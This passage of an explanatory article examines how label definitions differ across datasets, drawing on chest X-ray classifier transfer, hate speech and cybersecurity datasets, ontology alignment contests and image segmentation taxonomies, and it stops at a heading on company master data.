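The team used more than 200,000 X-rays from four large public collections: ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH); PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain; CheXpert, from Stanford; and MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. They added OpenI, a small collection from Indiana, and two sets of NIH images that people had relabelled, one by a Google team and one for a Kaggle competition. They read how each collection described its labels and matched the labels to 18 shared categories. For each collection,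 they trained three copies of a network from different random starting points, averaged the predictions, and measured AUC on every collection that had the label.

Over half of the labels transferred well. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion transferred best. The worst was "infiltration", a loose term for shadowing in the lungs. When models were transferred between NIH and PadChest, they did worse than chance on this label, tending to give higher scores to X-rays without it. Models trained on other datasets did poorly on NIH's pneumonia labels but well on those of other datasets, and the model trained on NIH also did poorly on pneumonia.

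Cohen and colleagues also compared different models' predictions for the same X-rays. Copies of the same model retrained from different random starting points agreed at a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, which is roughly the most agreement to expect between any two models. Models trained on different collections agreed poorly on the less common labels. For some labels, two models both scored well even though they disagreed about individual X-rays, which can happen when they make mistakes on different patients. For other labels, two models agreed closely but both scored badly, which would happen if their training sets shared a definition that the test set did not use.

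Cohen and colleagues reset each model's cut-off for every test set, so that a badly placed cut-off would not be mistaken for a failure to transfer. This hides some differences between label definitions, because a stricter definition often amounts to a higher cut-off. If one hospital reports any enlarged heart and another reports only severe enlargement, a model that ranks X-rays by heart size will have a high AUC at both, and resetting the cut-off will compensate for the difference. The good result for cardiomegaly therefore doesn't show that the hospitals in the study use the same threshold for reporting it.

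### One network with ninety outputs

Cohen and colleagues looked for differences in definition inside a model by training a single network on five datasets, with a separate output for each dataset and label (5 × 18 = 90 outputs). The network turns an X-ray into 1,024 numbers, called features. Each output multiplies the features by its own list of 1,024 weights and adds the results to get a score. If the outputs for "NIH pneumonia" and "PadChest pneumonia" had the same weights, they would give the same prediction for every X-ray.

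The weights for cardiomegaly and effusion were somewhat similar across datasets, but most others were very different. The team then retrained the network with a penalty that grew as the weights for the same label moved apart. Even with the penalty, the weights for some labels stayed apart, including those for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening. Cohen and colleagues took this as evidence that the same features required different predictions in different datasets.

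Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should stop treating a model's output as "pneumonia" and call it "NIH pneumonia", a category defined by its training data. A hospital could show its doctors several models' predictions, each with a note of where the model came from. They also advised against further training on the hospital's own data, because it may only teach the model local habits. But a hospital that wants to predict what its own radiologists would conclude has good reason to teach a model their habits.

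The names are a sensible precaution, but the weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Each output is trained only on its own dataset's X-rays, so its weights can drift wherever those X-rays don't vary. The five labels whose weights stayed apart also appear in only three of the collections, and one of these, OpenI, has between 3 and 68 positive cases of each. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't include, would train two outputs on random halves of one dataset, with identical labels, and measure how far apart their weights end up.

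### Scanners, patients and random seeds

Cohen and colleagues' main argument against scanners and patients as the cause is that both affect the whole X-ray. If a new machine made the model less accurate, one would expect accuracy to fall for all the labels, yet over half transferred well.

But some findings are harder to detect than others. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 12 datasets from six countries. They set each model to detect 95% of positive cases and measured its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly identified as negative. Across the nine models that give scores, average specificity was 0.34 for findings spread over the lungs, such as edema, and 0.15 for small, local ones, such as nodules. Cohen and colleagues had shrunk every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a slight change in sharpness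 could erase a nodule but leave an enlarged heart visible. Three of the five labels that stayed apart (mass, nodule and lung lesion) are local findings.

Poor image quality doesn't explain the infiltration result as easily, because it should push AUC down towards 0.5, the level of a coin toss, not below it. AUC falls below 0.5 when the features a model learned to link with infiltration at one hospital are more common in images without that label at the other. This could happen because the hospitals define infiltration differently, or because the model relies on a misleading cue, such as a bedside machine that one hospital uses for its sickest patients and the other for routine checks.

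Random variation in training is another possible cause. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly two networks represent the same X-rays. For each X-ray, they listed the ten others that each network's features placed closest to it, and counted how many appeared on both networks' lists. Networks that learned from labels and differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the starting point) shared 6% to 10% of these neighbours. Networks that learned in other ways, such as by matching X-rays to reports, shared 41% to 80%.

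So two networks can learn identical labels and still organise X-rays in very different ways. Their predictions may still be similar, since the label-trained networks were among the most accurate in the study. In a separate test on 18 public models, the researchers used 4,096 unlabelled X-rays to fit a simple linear conversion from one model's features to another's. Classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUC when transferred between models this way. This shows that models with few neighbours in common can contain much the same information, although the test did not include the pairs that differed only in seed.

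The table sets these rival causes against each of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons.

| Comparison | Could random seeds explain the result? | Could scanners or patients? |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on other collections | Unlikely, because each score averages three copies | Yes |
| Kappa between models | No, because retrained copies supply the baseline | Yes |
| Weights of the 90 outputs | Not directly, because all the outputs use one network's features | Yes |
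| Two sets of labels for the same images | No, because no model is involved | No |

The 2026 result matters most for the third row. It compares separately trained networks, so it doesn't refute a comparison within one network, but it is a reason not to assume that a large internal difference reflects a difference in definition. The same study also makes scanner differences a more plausible alternative explanation. A simple classifier using the models' features identified the correct scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 86% of X-rays, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common manufacturer.

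### The same images with different labels

Cohen and colleagues compared NIH's original labels with relabelled sets of the same images. Agreement on positive cases was generally poor, with an F1 score as low as 0.10 for pneumonia. NIH's labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports, whereas for the Kaggle competition a radiologist looked at each image and marked lung opacity. Because the competition was about detecting pneumonia, Cohen and colleagues counted this label as both "lung opacity" and "pneumonia". About 32% of the Kaggle X-rays and 0.5% of the NIH X-rays in their samples are positive for pneumonia, though the two samples don't contain exactly the same images.

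That is a clear definition mismatch, though the way the labels were matched helped create it. Where the Google and Kaggle sets both recorded opacity, F1 was 0.73, and some of the remaining disagreement would be expected between any two readers. Google's own three readers were not unanimous on opacity in 10% of images.

Two programs extracted labels from the same MIMIC-CXR reports, and their definite answers differed on at most 0.6% of cases for any label. Cohen and colleagues inferred that the problem came mainly from radiologists, who differ in training and in what they think is worth reporting, rather than from the labelling software.

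An audit by Rafferty and Rajan (2025), *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, casts doubt on this. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The labeling software had often misread statements that a finding was absent. For example, it recorded pneumonia from a report that there was no consolidation "to suggest pneumonia". These mistakes are label noise, but two programs that made the same ones would still agree almost perfectly.

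In the audit, Rafferty and Rajan renamed the datasets' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer", on a radiologist's advice. Agreement for this category was among the lowest, at 15% to 40%. Many lesions are not cancer, so a reviewer could reject the new name on an image whose original label was correct. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the low agreement to the software, but the renaming may explain much of it.

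### The same labelling rules and a failed transfer

Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven types of network on each of the four large collections and tested them on the others, averaging AUC over six categories. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert get their labels from the same program, with the same list of categories. NIH and PadChest use different programs, and PadChest's reports are in Spanish. If different labelling rules were the main obstacle, models should transfer better between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert than between other pairs.

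| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, range over seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.76–0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.50–0.58 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.56–0.70 |
| NIH | PadChest | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | NIH | 0.81–0.83 |

Models can evidently fail on a new dataset even when the same program labeled both datasets using the same rules. The two hospitals' radiologists may still write their reports differently, but nobody could tell that from the scores.

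The exact figures in this table may not be reliable. Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed throughout, and an average near 0.50 is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' finding that effusion and cardiomegaly transferred well.

 The near-chance scores may owe something to how the networks were trained.

Rafferty and Rajan then trained a network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost perfect, with an F1 of 0.993. A model trained on pooled collections could therefore tell the sources apart and learn a separate definition of the label for each one.

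Xu and colleagues' results fit this, though they don't prove it. One of their ten models was trained on the pooled labels of six public datasets. Its specificity was 0.15 lower on hospitals' own collections, which were not in its training data, than on public benchmarks. Xu and colleagues list label definitions among the possible causes, along with scanners, patients and reporting habits, but their data can't separate these. Their counts do show that a label can depart from its usual meaning. In TAIX-Ray, a German collection, 78% of X-rays count as showing consolidation but only 40% as showing lung opacity, although consolidation is normally one kind of opacity.

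### Hate speech datasets

Text datasets differ in where their comments come from and what people were discussing, and they use labels with overlapping meanings. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes "offensive" as the broadest term, "abusive" as implying intent, and hate speech as falling within both. A personal attack targets an individual, whether or not the person's identity is the reason.

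Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined several such datasets and found that classifiers could perform differently even on very generic categories, because definitions diverged or labelling was inconsistent. In a 2021 follow-up, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models...*, they found that how well a model transferred to another dataset depended on the type of model and on the category.

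In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025) broke the written definitions of six hate speech datasets into nine features, including whether slurs count and whether dominant groups, such as men or white people, can be targets. They trained models on each dataset and measured the share of hateful posts each model caught in the other five. Models did not tend to catch a larger share in datasets that defined hate speech similarly to the one they were trained on.

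The definitions in two of the datasets, a 2016 collection by Talat and Hovy and the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset (DGHS), matched on all nine features of the checklist. A model trained on DGHS caught 67% of the hateful posts in the Talat and Hovy collection, but a model trained on that collection caught 7% of those in DGHS. Both definitions name target groups, but the older collection concentrates on sexism and racism, so definitions can match on the checklist even when the datasets differ in the groups they cover.

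The share of hateful posts in the training data also mattered. The DGHS model caught 67% to 95% of hateful posts in every other dataset, while no other model caught more than 60% anywhere. But 54% of DGHS examples are hateful, compared with 5% to 32% elsewhere, so its model probably flags more posts of every kind. The measure doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every post would score 100%. When Khurana and colleagues made the DGHS training data less balanced, the model's results on other datasets fell significantly.

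Written definitions may also predict little because models don't learn them. Khurana and colleagues tested each model on short, plain sentences and found many failures on features that its dataset's definition explicitly covers. In the Talat and Hovy collection, only 0.8% of training examples mention trans people, and only two of those are labeled "sexist". DGHS excludes white people as targets, but the model trained on it flagged attacks on them. Many DGHS examples with the word "white" express white superiority, and 746 of them are labeled "hate" and 394 "not hate". The model may have learned to associate the word itself with hate, as Jigsaw's early classifiers did with "gay".

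### Cybersecurity labels that looked equivalent

Security analysts use software to find names of hackers, malicious programs and weaknesses in written reports. Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen (2025), in *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER*, tried to combine four datasets for this task, each with between 5 and 21 categories. They mapped the categories to four shared ones (organization, system, vulnerability and malware) and dropped those that did not fit. A model had to mark the right words and choose the right category. The table gives F1 on held-out text.

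| Tested on | Model trained on the same dataset | Best model trained on another | Worst model trained on another | Model trained on all four, with merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyNER | 0.73 | 0.55 (APTNER) | 0.16 (DNRTI) | 0.67 |
| DNRTI | 0.63 | 0.39 (APTNER) | 0.25 (CyNER) | 0.52 |
| AttackER | 0.61 | 0.32 (APTNER) | 0.24 (CyNER) | 0.51 |
| APTNER | 0.59 | 0.32 (CyNER) | 0.21 (DNRTI) | 0.49 |

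On every dataset, the model trained on it scored 0.18 to 0.29 higher than the best model trained on a different dataset. A model trained on all four datasets scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower than each dataset's own model, even though it had several times as much training text as most of the single-dataset models.

Jalocha and colleagues then read the errors and the training data, and found several pairs of categories that had looked equivalent in the datasets' documentation:

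- They mapped AttackER's "threat actor" to "organization". CyNER's annotators also used "organization" for companies that had acted maliciously, but they put the codenames of hacker groups under "malware". A CyNER model therefore labelled the group MuddyWater as malware.
- They mapped AttackER's "infrastructure" to "system". In CyNER, "system" covers named operating systems and software, so its model passed over phrases such as "server infrastructure".
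- They mapped DNRTI's "tool" to "system", but it includes families of malware as well as ordinary programs such as PowerShell and Word. No single shared category fits it.
- "Malware" itself varied. AttackER's annotators marked general phrases such as "the malware", while CyNER's mostly marked only names, such as "Riltok".

Models lost some points only because they gave the right words a different category name than the dataset did. When Jalocha and colleagues ignored the category and checked only whether a model had marked the right words, the DNRTI model's score on CyNER rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

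The best evidence again comes from identical input. Two of the datasets contain the same sentence about a hacker group called APT32 that sends malicious attachments through spear-phishing emails. Annotators for one dataset marked the group, the attachments (as malware) and "spear-phishing" (as a vulnerability), while those for the other marked only the group.

In another experiment, Jalocha and colleagues trained one network on all four datasets but gave it a separate output for each, with that dataset's original categories. Its scores stayed within 0.03 of those of separate models. Mixing the texts did little harm when each dataset kept its own labels, which also suggests that the merged labels caused much of the damage. The comparison is loose because there are more original categories than merged ones. Jalocha and colleagues also had no security expert check their mapping, and they acknowledge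 that their experiments don't fully separate the effects of conflicting labels from those of training.

### What a failed transfer can prove

A poor score on a second dataset proves only that something relevant has changed. To find out how much of the drop comes from the labels, someone has to change the labels while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model trained on source A scores 90% on A's held-back examples and 70% on B's. B's labellers then relabel A's held-back examples, and the model scores 75% against the new labels. The 20-point drop splits into two parts:

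(90 − 75) + (75 − 70) = 15 points from the labels + 5 points from the inputs

The 15 points include any careless mistakes by B's labellers, who should label some examples twice to show how consistent they are. The share of the drop attributed to the labels also depends on whose examples are relabelled. If disputed cases are more common in B's data, that share would be larger when A's labellers relabel B's examples.

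Cohen and colleagues came close to running half of this test for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Models did worse on this label outside the collections they were trained on, but they did well on the NIH images that Google's team had relabelled by hand. The NIH images themselves evidently caused the models little difficulty, although the relabelled set has only 72 positive cases.

A model can score well on a second dataset even if that dataset defines the label differently. The two definitions may differ only on cases that are rare in the test data, or only in strictness, which has little effect on AUC.

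## What ontology alignment shows about matching categories

Jalocha and colleagues discovered only after training their models that "threat actor" in one cybersecurity dataset was not the same category as "organization" in another. Comparing the categories more closely beforehand might have shown this. Computer scientists have spent more than twenty years developing software for such comparisons, a task they call ontology alignment or ontology matching. It is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

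An ontology is a set of categories written in a form that software can process. It gives each category a name and often synonyms, arranges the categories in a hierarchy, and may add logical rules, such as "nothing is both an artery and a vein". SNOMED CT, a large ontology for health care, has more than 350,000 categories. Training datasets rarely define their categories this explicitly, and many have only a flat list of label names and some instructions for the labellers.

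An alignment is a list of matches between two ontologies. Each match consists of a category from each ontology, the relation between them, and usually a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, two matches might be "heart attack is the same as myocardial infarction, 0.95" and "pneumonia falls within lung disease, 0.90." Two definitions of a label can be related in the same ways.

### How a matching program works

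An ontology of mouse anatomy with 2,744 categories and one of human anatomy with 3,304 have about nine million possible pairs between them, so matching programs begin with a quick comparison of names. They remove differences in capitalization and punctuation, then look for names or synonyms that are identical or nearly so.

Many programs also search for matches whose names look different by turning each category's name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and keeping the few candidates with the closest lists.

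The hierarchy helps separate the different meanings of a word. "Mercury" under "planets" and "Mercury" under "metals" have the same name but different parents and neighbours.

If two organisations have classified the same items, a program can also compare which items each category contains. Suppose two shops sell the same thousand products, and the products one shop files under "sofas" are the same ones the other files under "couches". The two categories then match, even though their names differ. This is the best evidence because it shows what each category covers, but many pairs of ontologies have no items in common.

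These comparisons can produce far more candidates than correct matches. Rovai (2026), in *Open Ontologies*, describes a program whose first version proposed 12,557 matches between the mouse and human ontologies, of which about 10% were right. Rovai then made the name comparison stricter and allowed each category at most one partner. Precision rose sharply, but the share of correct matches the program found fell from 85% to 73%. The one-partner rule also assumes that both ontologies divide the world equally finely. If one has "toxic" where the other has "insult" and "threat", the program can keep only one of two matches that are both partly right.

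### Two plausible matches that contradict each other

The last step is to check whether the matches make sense together. Suppose a botanist's ontology has tomatoes as a kind of fruit. A cook's ontology has them as a kind of vegetable, with a rule that nothing is both a fruit and a vegetable. A program proposes two matches, "tomato = tomato" and "fruit = fruit". Each looks perfect, but they have an absurd consequence:

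1. Every tomato is a fruit, according to the botanist.
2. "Fruit" means the same in both ontologies, so every tomato is also a fruit in the cook's sense.
3. "Tomato" means the same in both, so every tomato is a vegetable, according to the cook.
4. Nothing is both a fruit and a vegetable, so tomatoes can't exist.

Software called a reasoner can derive such consequences automatically, even when the chain runs through dozens of categories. Removing either match resolves the contradiction, so the reasoner cannot determine which one is wrong. A person can see that it is "fruit = fruit", because the cook and the botanist mean the same thing by "tomato" but not by "fruit". A common repair is to drop the match with the lower confidence, but this helps little when both pairs of names are identical.

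The contradiction also appears only because the cook wrote down that fruit and vegetables don't overlap. Without that rule, both matches would pass. A logical check can show that some match is wrong, but wrong matches can still pass. For most labels in training data, nobody has written enough rules for the check to find anything.

### The yearly contest

Researchers have compared matching programs since 2004 in the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI). The organisers choose pairs of ontologies and have a reference alignment for each pair, which is a list of matches they treat as correct. Precision is the share of a program's matches that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference matches that the program found. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 groups of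 tasks, called tracks.

The Anatomy track uses the mouse and human ontologies. This table gives results for five of the systems and a baseline that matches only identical names.

| System | Precision | Recall | Recall on matches with different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Agent-OM | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| LogMapBio | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
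| LogMap | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Identical names only | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

In the last row, names look almost perfectly reliable, with a precision of 0.997 before rounding. But these two ontologies are unusual. According to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) page, people had harmonised them by hand, which is why so many of the matches are easy. On the Conference track, which uses seven ontologies about organising academic conferences, the same baseline had a precision of only 0.76. So even when two ontologies cover the same narrow subject, matches based on a shared name can be wrong about a quarter of the time, judged against the reference.

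The organisers also checked the Anatomy alignments with a reasoner. An alignment is coherent if the merged ontologies contain no impossible categories, such as the tomatoes above. According to OAEI (2025), only four of the 11 systems produced coherent alignments, and all four are versions of LogMap, a program that repairs contradictions while matching. Matcha had the best overall score, but its alignment was not coherent.

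The Bio-ML track is harder and uses five pairs of medical ontologies. In *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) give precision and recall for their own systems, which ranked first and second on average.

| Ontologies | LogMapBio precision | LogMapBio recall | LogMapLLM precision | LogMapLLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCIT and DOID) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
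| Diseases (OMIM and ORDO) | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Body parts (SNOMED and FMA) | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Tumours (SNOMED and NCIT) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Drugs (SNOMED and NCIT) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

LogMapBio uses other medical ontologies as bridges: if a category in A matches one in C, and that one matches a category in B, then the categories in A and B probably match. It doesn't use a language model. LogMapLLM adds one, Gemini 2.5, to plain LogMap, but only to judge LogMap's uncertain matches. Adding the language model raised precision by 5 to 11 percentage points on the five tasks but hardly changed recall on most of them. This is to be expected, since the model can reject bad candidates but isn't given the matches that LogMap missed.

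Giving language models a larger role had mixed results. Agent-OM, which relies on them throughout, came second on Anatomy, but its F1 on four of the Bio-ML tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.75, well below the leading systems' scores. These results are from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Whoever judges the uncertain matches, human or machine, has to be very accurate. Another track simulates an expert who gives some wrong answers. When the expert got 10% of LogMap's anatomy questions wrong, a quarter of the "yes" answers were mistaken. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the matches LogMap sent to the expert were wrong, so even a small error rate led to many wrong matches being accepted.

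### What the reference alignments leave out

A precision of 0.95 means that 95% of a program's matches are in the reference, a list of matches compiled by experts. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026) point out in *Crowd-OM* that the experts rely on their own opinions, which depend on context. For example, "NCI" means the National Cancer Institute to most people in medical research, but in Australian research it more likely means the National Computational Infrastructure. Language models also propose matches that the experts didn't list, which the contest counts as errors although some may be correct.

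Qiang and colleagues suggest letting a crowd vote on the disputed matches, giving more weight to people who do well on test questions. They tried this only with simulated voters, and the simulation relied on the assumption they question, that the reference is complete.

The organisers of the Conference track asked a group of people whether they agreed with each of the experts' matches, then scored the systems again, counting only matches that at least half the group accepted. Recall for the ALIN system rose from 0.70 to 0.81, although its output had not changed. The changes in precision and recall for five systems all imply that about a fifth of the experts' matches were accepted by fewer than half the group. Experts and ordinary users apparently disagree about whether many pairs of categories are the same.

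Most references also record only equivalence. On the Anatomy track, the organisers delete every other kind of match before scoring, so a program gets no credit for correctly finding that one category contains another. In 2025 they added the Beyond Equivalence track, which also covers containment and overlap. Five of its ten tasks involve schemes that companies use to classify products. In four of those five, partial overlaps outnumber equivalences by more than 40 to one. The reference for the schemes eClass and UNSPSC, for example, lists 329 equivalences and 55,573 overlaps.

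This exaggerates how rare equivalence is, because a category can have only one true equivalent but can overlap with dozens of others. Still, programs that look only for equivalences miss most of the relations between these schemes. On the product tasks, no system averaged an F1 above 0.13, even on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a category that overlaps with the right one. The high scores on Anatomy therefore show that programs can find equivalent categories where many exist, but provide little evidence that they can recognise a definition mismatch.

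### Seven image datasets and one set of labels

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to combine collections of labelled images. Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *MSeg*, merged seven datasets for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a category to every pixel of a picture. The datasets cover everyday photographs, rooms and street scenes from several countries. Pooling them and combining synonyms left 316 categories, many of which conflicted. The team cut these to 194 by comparing the labelled images, not just the names, and following a fixed set of rules:

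- If two categories mean the same thing, combine them. "On rails" in one dataset was "train" in another.
- If a category appears in only one dataset, and the objects it covers are absent from the others' images, keep it. Only the Indian driving dataset had auto-rickshaws.
- If one category contains another, split the larger one where possible. Two datasets used "person" for people that a third divided into pedestrians, bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders, so the team split "person".
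- If splitting is impractical, merge the smaller category into the larger. Dividing "vegetation" into trees and flowers would have meant drawing new outlines, and workers could not reliably tell a dining table from other tables.
- If neither category contains the other, mark the affected areas as unlabelled.

Merging categories takes only a line of code, but it discards distinctions that someone paid to have labelled. Splitting categories keeps those distinctions, but someone has to look at every example again. Lambert and colleagues split 31 categories, which required online workers to sort 221,323 outlined objects. Five people judged each batch, and the team accepted a batch only if the workers had answered every hidden test question in it correctly. The relabelling took 1.34 years of working time.

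The team then trained one model on the result and tested it on six datasets outside its training data. The scores below measure how well the predicted areas match the true ones, averaged over categories, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Test dataset | Naive merge | New categories, no relabelling | New categories and relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday) | 17.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Context (everyday) | 19.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
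| CamVid (driving) | 56.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| WildDash (driving) | 55.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| KITTI (driving) | 61.6 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| ScanNet (indoor) | 45.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| Overall | 33.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the new categories, and the expensive relabelling added only 1.6 points overall. But the comparison makes the naive merge look worse than it was. The team scored that model by matching test categories to training categories only when their names were identical, so a correct answer under another name would not count. The overall score is also a harmonic mean, which a few very low numbers pull down sharply. On WildDash and KITTI, the naive merge was only about four to seven points behind.

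Relabelling helped most on ScanNet's indoor scenes, adding five points. Without it, the new categories did worse there than the naive merge. Lambert and colleagues mention that one source dataset had labelled kitchen counters inaccurately and that the model could learn from the corrected labels. This benefit came from fixing label noise rather than reconciling definitions.

On the seven datasets it was trained on, the combined model did about as well as models trained on each dataset alone, and sometimes better. In the same comparison, the cybersecurity models with merged labels lost accuracy. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but Lambert and colleagues looked at the images before deciding which categories matched, whereas the cybersecurity team discovered several mismatches afterwards.

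Merging categories lowered a model's score when the test required the lost distinctions. In a 2020 competition, the MSeg model scored 34.2 on a driving dataset with 65 categories, behind the winner's 40.4. It could not identify 19 of those categories because the team had merged them into larger ones. On the other 46, it scored 48.3 and the winner scored 43.5.

### Inferring relations from the images

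Checking every category by hand becomes impractical as datasets multiply. Uijlings, Mensink and Ferrari (2022), in *The Missing Link*, tried to automate the comparison by training a model on each dataset and running it on the other's images. For a category *a* in dataset A and *b* in dataset B, they computed

*S*(*a*→*b*) = the average probability that A's model gives to *a* on objects that B labels *b*

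and the same in the other direction. If both numbers are high, the categories cover much the same things. If they are very unequal, one category probably contains the other. Suppose A's model calls 90% of B's cats "animal", while B's model calls only 15% of A's animals "cat". "Animal" must then be the larger category. The method needs no shared images, because each model stands in for the labellers of the dataset it learned from.

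Uijlings and colleagues tested this on two collections of everyday photographs, ADE20K and COCO, and one of driving scenes. They took the correct relations from MSeg's relabelled data, with some checking by hand. Their best version, which combined images with WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, identified the type of relation with an average accuracy of 57%, compared with 56% for images alone and 46% for WordNet alone. Looking at examples helped, but the method still made many mistakes. The best version can't detect partial overlap, since it only decides whether two categories are the same or which is larger.

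The individual cases are more instructive than the averages. Both ADE20K and COCO have a "tent" category, but COCO's also includes awnings. ADE20K's "minibike" sounds like a miniature motorcycle but covers full-sized ones, so it matches COCO's "motorcycle". "Stove" in ADE20K means the cooking surface and any oven below it, and "oven" in COCO means the heated compartment and any stove on top. Most kitchens have both in one appliance, so the two labels usually mark the same object, but a separate hob is only a "stove" and a wall oven is only an "oven". In another test, COCO's "horse" matched ImageNet's "sorrel", which can mean a reddish horse but more often means a plant.

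Labels were sometimes inconsistent even within one dataset. ADE20K's labellers put computer monitors under "monitor", "computer" and "crt screen", while COCO's called every display a "tv". If the labellers of one dataset used its categories interchangeably, no match between those categories and another dataset's can be exactly right.

In tests across datasets, a model may also fail on an object only because the photograph looks unfamiliar. Uijlings and colleagues reduced this risk by using only objects that a model trained on their own dataset had classified correctly. Accuracy was still lower between COCO and the driving scenes (53%) than between the two collections of everyday photographs (62%), although the categories differed as well as the pictures.

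### What language models have added

In the several years since both image projects, researchers have automated some relabelling for object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects, and language models can now help compare definitions. In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for an equivalent category and, if it finds none, for the smallest category that contains the one in question. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first examines the five candidates with the closest embeddings. If it finds a possible equivalent, it checks whether that candidate's nearest parent or child fits better. Otherwise it looks for a containing category among the five, then their parents, then their grandparents.

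On three pairs of medical ontologies, AgentMap gave the right answer for 94% to 98% of the categories that had an equivalent, and for 35% to 51% of those that had only a broader category containing them. On a smaller pair about food, the figures were 75% and 17%. Every category in the test had a correct answer, so the system never had to detect that a category had no match, as contest systems must.

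The containment figures may understate how well the systems performed. Song and colleagues created these cases by deleting a category's equivalent from the second ontology and counting the deleted category's parent as the only right answer. A system that chose the grandparent would score nothing, even though the grandparent also contains the original category. The gap is still large, and *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In that study, language models proposed good matches for categories with similar names but were less reliable at choosing the relation between them.

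AgentMap also has a rule that could hide a definition mismatch. If any of the 20 closest candidates shares a name or synonym with the category, and the language model has found only a broader category, the system overrides the language model's answer and records an equivalence. On the two datasets with "tent", this would give the wrong relation even if the language model had found the right one.

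### What a correct mapping can't convert

Even a perfect alignment isn't enough to relabel every example. Suppose source A has marked each example "yes" or "no" for its version of a category, and a developer wants to relabel the examples using source B's definition. The relation between the two definitions determines the new label for only some of them.

| How A's category relates to B's | If A's label is "yes", B's is | If A's label is "no", B's is |
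|---|---|---|
| The same | Yes | No |
| A's falls within B's | Yes | Unknown |
| A's contains B's | Unknown | No |
| They partly overlap | Unknown | Unknown |
| They have nothing in common | No | Unknown |

When one definition of a category contains another, a developer can avoid much of the relabeling. Jigsaw's "or" rule for toxic comments covers every comment that its "and" definition covers, so a developer converting "or" labels to "and" labels can keep every "not toxic" label and have people reread only the toxic comments. If one comment in ten is labeled toxic, nine tenths of the data needs no rereading. A model may be able to do some of the checking. Uijlings and colleagues used a model trained on COCO to sort ADE20K's "animal" objects into cows, dogs, zebras and so on, and most of the new labels were accurate.

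Categories are hard to match when they only partly overlap. ADE20K has a category "floor", and COCO has one for rugs. A fitted carpet belongs to both, a wooden floor only to the first and a doormat only to the second. COCO's other labels settle some examples, since anything labelled a wooden floor in COCO is also a floor in ADE20K. But an object labelled a rug in COCO could be a fitted carpet or a doormat, and a person or a model has to look at it to tell which. Lambert and colleagues would also have had to redraw outlines in such cases, so they left those areas unlabelled and lost the data.

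A match that combines several categories or properties can sometimes replace this work. With a rule such as "an accepted paper is a paper whose decision is acceptance", software can convert the records without anyone reading them. The OAEI has a track for such matches, but programs are still poor at finding them. Matcha, the only entrant for one set of conference ontologies in 2025, found no correct matches.

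Such a rule also works only if the data include the information it depends on. The gaming chat owners, for example, object to friendly swearing when it is aimed at new players. Software could apply that rule to every comment already marked as friendly swearing only if the dataset records who received each comment and how long they had been playing.

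## Case reports from company data management

Companies run into conflicting definitions in their own records. A software firm's sales team may count anyone with a contract as a customer, while its billing team counts anyone who gets an invoice and its support team counts anyone who uses the product. If a parent company pays for software that three of its subsidiaries use, billing counts one customer and support counts three. Each count works for the team that keeps it, and the difference causes trouble only when someone asks how many customers the firm has.

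An organisation's master data are its shared records of basic entities, such as customers, products and suppliers. Master data management keeps those records consistent across departments. Conflicts arise because departments build their systems separately, and because a firm that buys another inherits a second set of databases. According to *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), billing and network operations in broadband companies can report different numbers of subscribers because nobody has set a single definition of a subscriber.

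### How companies build a golden record

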